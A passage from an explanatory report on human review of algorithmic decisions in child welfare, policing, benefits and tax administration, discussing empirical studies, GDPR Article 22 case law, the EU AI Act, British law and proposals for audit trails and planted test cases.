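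Snow identifies five conditions that distinguished those who combined the tool with their judgement from those who ignored it.

| Condition | Combined it with their judgement | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources and what it predicted | Knew little about its data or how it worked |
| View of human judgement | Recognised its limits and biases | Thought it superior |
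| Value of the tool | Thought it helped them work faster and miss less | Thought it added nothing |
| Chance to modify it | Could give feedback or suggest improvements | Felt unable to change anything |
| Match with expectations | Found that it mostly confirmed their own view | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

Some of these conditions may be results rather than causes, so they should not be read simply as a list of things an agency should provide. A social worker who finds a tool useful will probably make the effort to learn how it works. People who had received the same training on the same tool understood it very differently, so the difference does not seem to come from training. The last condition is also a doubtful goal. Snow regards it as a form of confirmation bias, and an agency should not want officials to trust a tool merely because it agrees with them.

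The evidence is strongest for the chance to modify the tool, because Snow can compare two users of the same tool. Both knew that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without effect and ignored the tool. She had once visited a school to discuss a child it had flagged and learned that the child had died. The other had joined a pilot to make the data more current, and she used the tool despite its faults. Two people are a small sample, and the first had also had the worse experience. But an agency can easily act on this finding by responding to its staff's complaints.

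Snow's categories also depend on interpretation. One practitioner said she would telephone a school about a child's attendance even if the tool showed it was perfect. Snow counts this as ignoring the tool, but a careful reviewer would also do this with information that might be out of date. Snow also found signs of bias in seven of the nine who combined the tool with their judgement. Several would treat a low-risk child more cautiously after hearing that a nearly identical case the week before had turned out to involve abuse, and some admitted they would be acting out of worry. But a missed case is also evidence that the tool can miss others like it, so some extra caution is reasonable.

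The one case of deference shows why general questions about habits are unreliable. The practitioner said the number of warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child who had five flags, and whom the practitioner had met and had no concerns about, the practitioner said she would investigate at once. Snow suggests this may have been caution rather than automation bias, because an unnecessary investigation seems less serious than a missed case of abuse. Nobody described the more worrying kind of deference, in which a low score leads a social worker to close a case she believes is dangerous.

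People may be reluctant to admit that they based decisions solely on the tool, because at least one site had told staff not to. The tools' designers had also arranged the interviews, but five people still said that they ignored the tool. At two of the four sites, staff were not yet using the tool in their everyday work and could only say what they expected to do.

Snow's findings conflict with the Polish ones less than they seem to, because Snow counted people while the ministry counted decisions. If Snow had asked 13 Polish counsellors whether they always followed the computer, about six could truthfully have said that they had overridden it, even though counsellors nationwide accepted more than 99% of its results. An official can sincerely say she uses her own judgement even if she overrides the computer only a few times a year.

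Working conditions probably explain part of the remaining difference. Snow's practitioners were social workers whose tools gave them one more piece of information about a family. The Polish counsellors had about five minutes, and their tool produced a classification that stood unless they typed a reason for changing it.

### What call screeners in Allegheny County know

The call screeners in Allegheny County, whose decisions appeared to limit the harm from a faulty score, have also explained how they use their tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) used contextual inquiry in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visiting people at work and asking about a task as they did it. This reveals habits that people forget to mention in an interview, although being watched may make people more careful than usual.

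Kawakami and colleagues found four influences on how far the workers relied on the score. The workers had information about cases that the model lacked, and they had views about what the tool did better and worse than they did. They were also aware of organisational pressures and incentives around its use, and they noticed that the tool predicted something other than what they had to decide.

The last of these matters when judging an override, because a score can accurately predict that a child will later be removed from home and still be a poor guide to whether the current report needs an investigator.

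Officials' reasons can also be sincere and wrong. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of related research in the county, quotes a worker who objected to the tool's use of old prison records. A prison term ten years ago, she said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of the family in front of her, and ignoring such records may be fairer to groups that the police arrest more often. But it takes data to determine whether an old prison term predicts harm to children, and the less skilled bail judges presumably also had reasons for relying on the facts they did.

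Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (2024) states that screeners always keep the discretion to use the score as part of a holistic view of risk. Organisational pressure can still make them feel that they should not use that discretion too often. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which is based on time spent inside a Wisconsin agency with two algorithms, likewise describes staff who used them under pressure from the legislature and their own organisation.

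### Similar police tools in Berlin and Amsterdam

If organisational pressure affects how officials treat an algorithm, similar tools should produce different behaviour in different organisations. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels examined this in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (2021) by studying police forces in Berlin and Amsterdam, which both used software to predict where crime was most likely. They chose the two forces for their comparable technology and dissimilar organisations. They interviewed staff at several levels and read policy documents.

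Berlin's KrimPro system divided the city into squares of 400 by 400 metres and gave each a daily risk score for burglary. A square marked high-risk kept that status for three days. Headquarters staff sent colour-coded maps to local police departments. According to the summary in Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, local staff had no training in the system and saw it as a black box, but felt strong pressure to follow its advice. Management monitored whether they complied.

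Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) produced a map of high-risk areas for intelligence specialists, who could choose which types of crime to display. They added their own knowledge before writing weekly reports and briefing street officers. The force insisted that they use CAS but did not monitor whether they followed it. Most of the specialists found it helpful, and a minority thought it added nothing.

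Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin arrangement an "algorithmic cage" and the Amsterdam one an "algorithmic colleague", and attribute the difference to the two forces' administrative cultures. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021) uses Berlin to illustrate an ideal type of organisation that automates professional work. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model, so this does not mean that every Berlin officer had lost her discretion.

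The comparison is convincing evidence that software does not by itself determine how much discretion officials have. It is weaker evidence of why Berlin and Amsterdam differed. Culture is one possible cause, but the police forces also gave the maps to different people. An intelligence specialist who works with a system every week and can adjust it has more opportunity to question it than a local officer who receives a finished map. Berlin could have tested this by training a specialist in some local departments but not others. With only two forces, interviews cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of training, job and culture.

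Amsterdam's arrangement gave professional judgement more room but did not necessarily correct the forecasts. The Netherlands Court of Audit criticised CAS in 2022 because police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, which probably biased its predictions. Dutch police have since decided to stop using it, NL Times reports. A specialist who knows a district through those same patrols may well agree with a biased forecast and sincerely tell an interviewer that she checked it against her own experience.

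## What the law requires of human reviewers and their records

An interviewer has to take a police specialist's word that she checked a forecast against her own knowledge. European courts and regulators want evidence of such checks, because the quality of an official's review can determine which legal rules apply to a decision.

### Article 22 and the official's part in a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suppose a caseworker in an EU country refuses a warehouse worker's benefit claim on a tool's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply if the caseworker read the worker's pay stubs and was free to approve the claim. But if the caseworker clicked "accept" without opening the file, the refusal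 may count as solely automated even though an official signed it.

An organisation may make solely automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. Contracts and consent rarely fit the relationship between a government and a claimant, so a public body usually needs a law that authorises the decision. It must also give the claimant meaningful information about the system's logic, and she must be able to put her case to a person and contest the result.

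If an official genuinely reviewed the recommendation, these extra duties do not apply, although the GDPR's general rules on accuracy and fairness still do. A claimant therefore has the most rights under Article 22 when the review was worst, but she will find them hard to use because the refusal letter looks the same whether or not the review was genuine.

### When a score is already the decision

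The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions.

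Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA's computers did automatically. As for the effect, the German judges who referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a score can itself be the decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it.

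The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score might have a different legal status if lenders treated it as one fact among several. If this reasoning applies to public bodies, a tool's legal status could change after an agency buys it, as officials get used to following it.

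The Polish profiling tool would have been an obvious candidate, since counsellors changed only 0.58% of its results. But a high acceptance rate is as ambiguous in court as in research. If a score is accurate, even a careful bank will refuse nearly everyone who scores badly, and the judgment does not depend on whether bank staff looked at anything else. An agency could also argue that there is no gap to close when the same organisation calculates the score and employs the reviewer, since it can explain both the score and the reviewer's decision.

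In its advice on the tax administration's tools for selecting cases to review, the Dutch data protection authority accepted automated risk selection without a specific law, provided that the administration had dealt with the risk of discrimination and that an official meaningfully reviewed the case before any serious consequences followed (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

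In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers had asked for the information behind those decisions, and Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to these drivers, and the court had no examples of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent.

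Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that would explain the decisions. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three of the four drivers, while the evidence about the fourth was insufficient. The court issued two other related rulings on the same day, and Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, expects all three to have major consequences for the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

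Uber is a private company, but Article 22 also covers public bodies. Since Uber lost for lack of evidence, even a diligent review team might have lost if it had kept no notes. An agency that may have to defend its reviews therefore has good reason to keep an audit trail. It even has a reason to welcome some overrides, because documented overrides are an easy way to show that officials have real influence. A cynical agency could produce such evidence by encouraging staff to reject a few recommendations in unimportant cases.

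### The Dutch guidance on workload, authority and screens

The Uber ruling shows what a court may find insufficient. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, gives more detail on what agencies should provide. The authority published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

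Under the draft, the less time an official has for a review, the less meaningful the review is. The draft sets no minimum, because a suitable time depends on the decision, but it suggests that agencies go through the process with their reviewers several times to estimate how long reviewers need. It also warns against daily quotas. Poland's five-minute interviews would not automatically have failed this standard, but the ministry would have had to explain why five minutes was enough to decide what help someone could get.

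The draft expects officials to have the authority to overrule the tool, and to overrule it when necessary. A strict hierarchy or harsh punishment for mistakes can prevent this even if officials have the formal power. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of the Polish job centres, citing Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's research. During the pilot, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The logging may therefore have mattered less than what the trainer said about it. The draft treats the warning as only part of the reason for the few corrections, and the counsellors were also short of time.

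The advice on interfaces is the most concrete. A risk score shown in red can make a claimant look guilty, and an official can learn almost nothing from a bare "0.5". Whatever she sees first may influence how she reads the rest. If officials work down a list sorted alphabetically by town, they may investigate more people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer. The draft suggests adding control questions, having officials decide some cases without the tool, and including randomly chosen people whom the tool did not select, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with benefit advances.

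The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presents its draft guidance as a tool, not a checklist. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents to the consultation asked about the guidance's legal status. Whatever its legal status, the authority uses the guidance in its supervision. In August 2025 it cited the final version in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which accompanied a letter to the Dutch tax administration. The authority warned that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an official so much that the official's decision counts as solely automated.

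The tax administration was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The authority told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful and to submit a plan by 1 December 2025.

In the authority's view, a light check of a tax return does not normally affect someone significantly. The effect can become significant if the same people are selected year after year, or if the administration shares their risk label with other public bodies. An official who approves such a return corrects that decision but does not necessarily remove the label.

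### Logs and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both the tools and how agencies use them. It classes many systems used in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts as high-risk. The duties in the table were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

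| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider of the system | Build in automatic logs that help to trace risks and monitor the system's operation | Whether the log must show what the official decided, and why |
| 14 | The provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output | Whether officials do this in practice |
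| 26 | The agency that uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | How much time officials get, and how managers treat overrides |

Article 12 deals more with recording what the system does than with recording what officials do. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. An agency using a benefits tool could log all of the system's outputs without recording how officials responded to them. It could argue that the Act requires nothing more, although a regulator might reply that nobody can monitor an advisory tool without knowing when officials reject its advice.

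Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable officials to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is easier than preventing it. Experiments on reliance give only mixed support for such warnings, and officials who know about the bias still need time to review the case file.

These duties may not apply to many older tools, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The definition would probably have excluded the Polish questionnaire, because civil servants had assigned its points. It might also have excluded many of the Dutch tax tools, since only a small number used machine learning to set or weight their criteria. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, so it can still apply to simple tools.

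### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

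For most solely automated decisions, a British organisation no longer needs the contract, consent or specific law that Article 22 required. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, so they will often cover decisions about disability benefits.

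This weakens the incentive that the Uber ruling created. If a British agency's reviewers only click "accept", the agency can often admit that its decisions are automated and offer the safeguards, whereas a Dutch agency in the same position might be acting unlawfully. Admitting this may be more honest than employing people just to click, but the claimant then has to know that she can ask for a review. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could require that reviewers have enough time and access to the file, or could accept something quite superficial.

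The Information Commissioner's Office wrote its main guidance on AI before the Act and marked it under review when the Act passed. In 2025 it promised new guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice. Under the existing guidance, reviewers should weigh a recommendation against all the available data and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Privacy International makes a similar argument in its complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool.

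### Protection for an official who overrides

These laws all address whether an official can override a recommendation, but none directly protects her if she does. The AI Act requires the agency to give her authority and support, but it doesn't forbid a manager from lowering her performance rating for using that authority too often. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but rejecting a recommendation is not the same as reporting a breach.

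EU law protects some people from retaliation for doing oversight work. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing that job. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies such as Uber, requires that staff who oversee automated decisions have the authority to override them. National law must also protect these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for carrying out this role. The directive does not cover a caseworker who reviews a benefits tool's recommendations, even though she may do much the same work.

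The Dutch draft comes closest to filling this gap. It recommends that officials not be punished for a mistake they make when going against the algorithm, and that their training assure them of this. But it also says that wrong decisions may have consequences for the official, without explaining when those consequences amount to punishment. An official would find it hard to rely on this advice in a dispute with her employer.

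An official who overrides recommendations has some indirect protection against being disciplined for it. If an agency disciplines officials for overriding, a claimant can use this as evidence that their review was not meaningful, which may make the agency's decisions unlawful under Article 22. This risk gives the agency a reason not to discipline them. However, only the claimant can bring this case, and she is unlikely to know how the agency treats its staff.

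### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind rest on an assumption nobody has properly examined. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he collected on the oversight of government algorithms, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. The others stressed officials' discretion or required their involvement to be meaningful. Policymakers justified these rules by appealing to human rights and dignity, but rarely cited evidence that oversight protected either.

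Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can also blame that person if something goes wrong.

The Dutch tax figures fit this worry. The administration reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of its tools, but it had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than 10%, although data protection law usually requires one for such processing. About 40% of the tools used selection criteria based on general experience, which the regulator did not consider an adequate justification. The figures show that an agency can have many reviewers and little evidence that what they review is sound, though they do not show that the administration neglected the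 tools because officials reviewed the results.

Under Green's alternative, an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. It must then publish this justification and obtain approval after public review before it uses the tool. If a tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer.

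One reply to Green is that the evidence on oversight has become more mixed. Allegheny County's screeners seem to have limited the harm from faulty scores, and a minority of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. Green's claim that oversight is unreliable allows for such successes. The mixed results also support his demand for local evidence, since the same kind of review can help in one agency and do harm in another.

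Lawyers can also object that a human reviewer does not make a faulty tool lawful. The GDPR's rules on fairness and accuracy apply with or without a reviewer, and the first of the Dutch authority's conditions for risk selection concerns discrimination. In its draft guidance, the authority warns that focusing on the review process can hide a larger problem, such as an inherently unethical decision. It also cites a 2024 event at which Green and another researcher discussed how officials can take the blame for a badly designed process. Regulators have therefore accepted part of Green's criticism, although the tax administration's record suggests that agencies have been slower to do so.

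The demand for proof in advance is harder to meet. Short experiments can't show the effects of habit and workload, which may appear only after months of use. The best evidence from Allegheny came from a software fault in a live system. If an agency must prove beforehand that its officials will stay attentive for years, it may never adopt a useful tool. It could instead test officials on closed cases with known answers, then get approval for a limited period, after which it would have to show how they had performed. The agency would still bear the burden of proof, but it wouldn't need to produce evidence from real use before that use began.

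Green's test applies to new tools but not to the officials already making the decisions. If an agency rejects a tool for lack of evidence, a claimant's result may still depend heavily on which official decides the case, as it did on the judge in the Miami immigration court. Still, there is reason to hold a tool to a higher standard, because it can repeat the same mistake in every office on the same day.

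Public approval would add democratic legitimacy, but it would not necessarily lead to better tools, because voters may care little about errors that affect migrants or benefit claimants. The AI Act adopts only part of the idea. Before a public body first uses most high-risk systems, it will have to assess their impact on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight. It will not have to prove that these arrangements work or get the public to approve them.

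### Rules for a better audit trail

The law leaves much about logs open, so agencies could improve them without waiting for legislation. One proposal is to require officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it. The Dutch draft already calls for training that prepares officials to justify either choice. As the threshold model showed, this requirement would remove only part of the deterrent to overriding. But it would also help the agency in court, because the people who sue will often be those whose claims an official refused on the algorithm's recommendation.

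Officials given a general box for reasons will soon just write "agree". A better form would have them name the fact they checked, for example "pay stub of 14 January", so that a reviewer can later confirm that the document exists and supports the decision. If this takes 30 seconds per case, an official who handles 60 cases a day will spend half an hour on it. An agency could reduce that time by requiring the entry only for refusals and a random sample of approvals.

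Reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations would find mistakes that the tool did not flag and the official did not notice. This does not require a large team. If reviewers examine 300 random acceptances and find no errors, the error rate across all acceptances is probably below 1%. At that rate, an office that accepts 10,000 recommendations a month could still make up to 100 wrong decisions a month. Here too, the reviewers should work without seeing the recommendation.

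The Dutch draft also proposes what it calls mystery shopping, in which the agency introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether officials notice. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted cases have a known answer, which real cases often lack, and they give officials a reason to stay alert when a good tool seldom makes mistakes. The agency has to intercept these cases before they affect a real claimant. It should also plant some recommendations that look odd but are correct, since a test of only errors would reward officials for rejecting everything suspicious.

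Such tests measure an office's detection rate much more precisely than an individual's. If an official catches eight out of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, so a ranking of staff by their individual results would mostly reflect luck. If 40 officials each review ten planted errors and together catch 320 of the 400, the office's rate is probably between 76% and 84%.

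One reason to separate the search for faults from staff appraisal is that officials may hide their doubts if the log counts against them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking how often officials reject the tool's output, but warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. A separate unit could analyse the log and give managers only totals for each office. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, rather than the aviation regulator, to address a similar conflict.

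The GDPR offers some support for keeping override logs separate from staff discipline. Organisations may not reuse personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for, and this rule protects staff as well as claimants. If an agency says it keeps the log only to find faults in the tool, it will have difficulty using the log to discipline someone. But it can avoid this by announcing both purposes at the start, so officials would need a written commitment on how managers may use the log.

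The separation cannot be complete, because a claimant who appeals needs to know why an official refused her, and an agency has to be able to find out if someone overrides lenient recommendations mainly for Black defendants, as judges did in Kentucky. The unit that holds the log could identify an official when a claimant appeals or when many cases show a serious pattern. Otherwise it could keep the official's name from her manager, even if a single override turned out badly.
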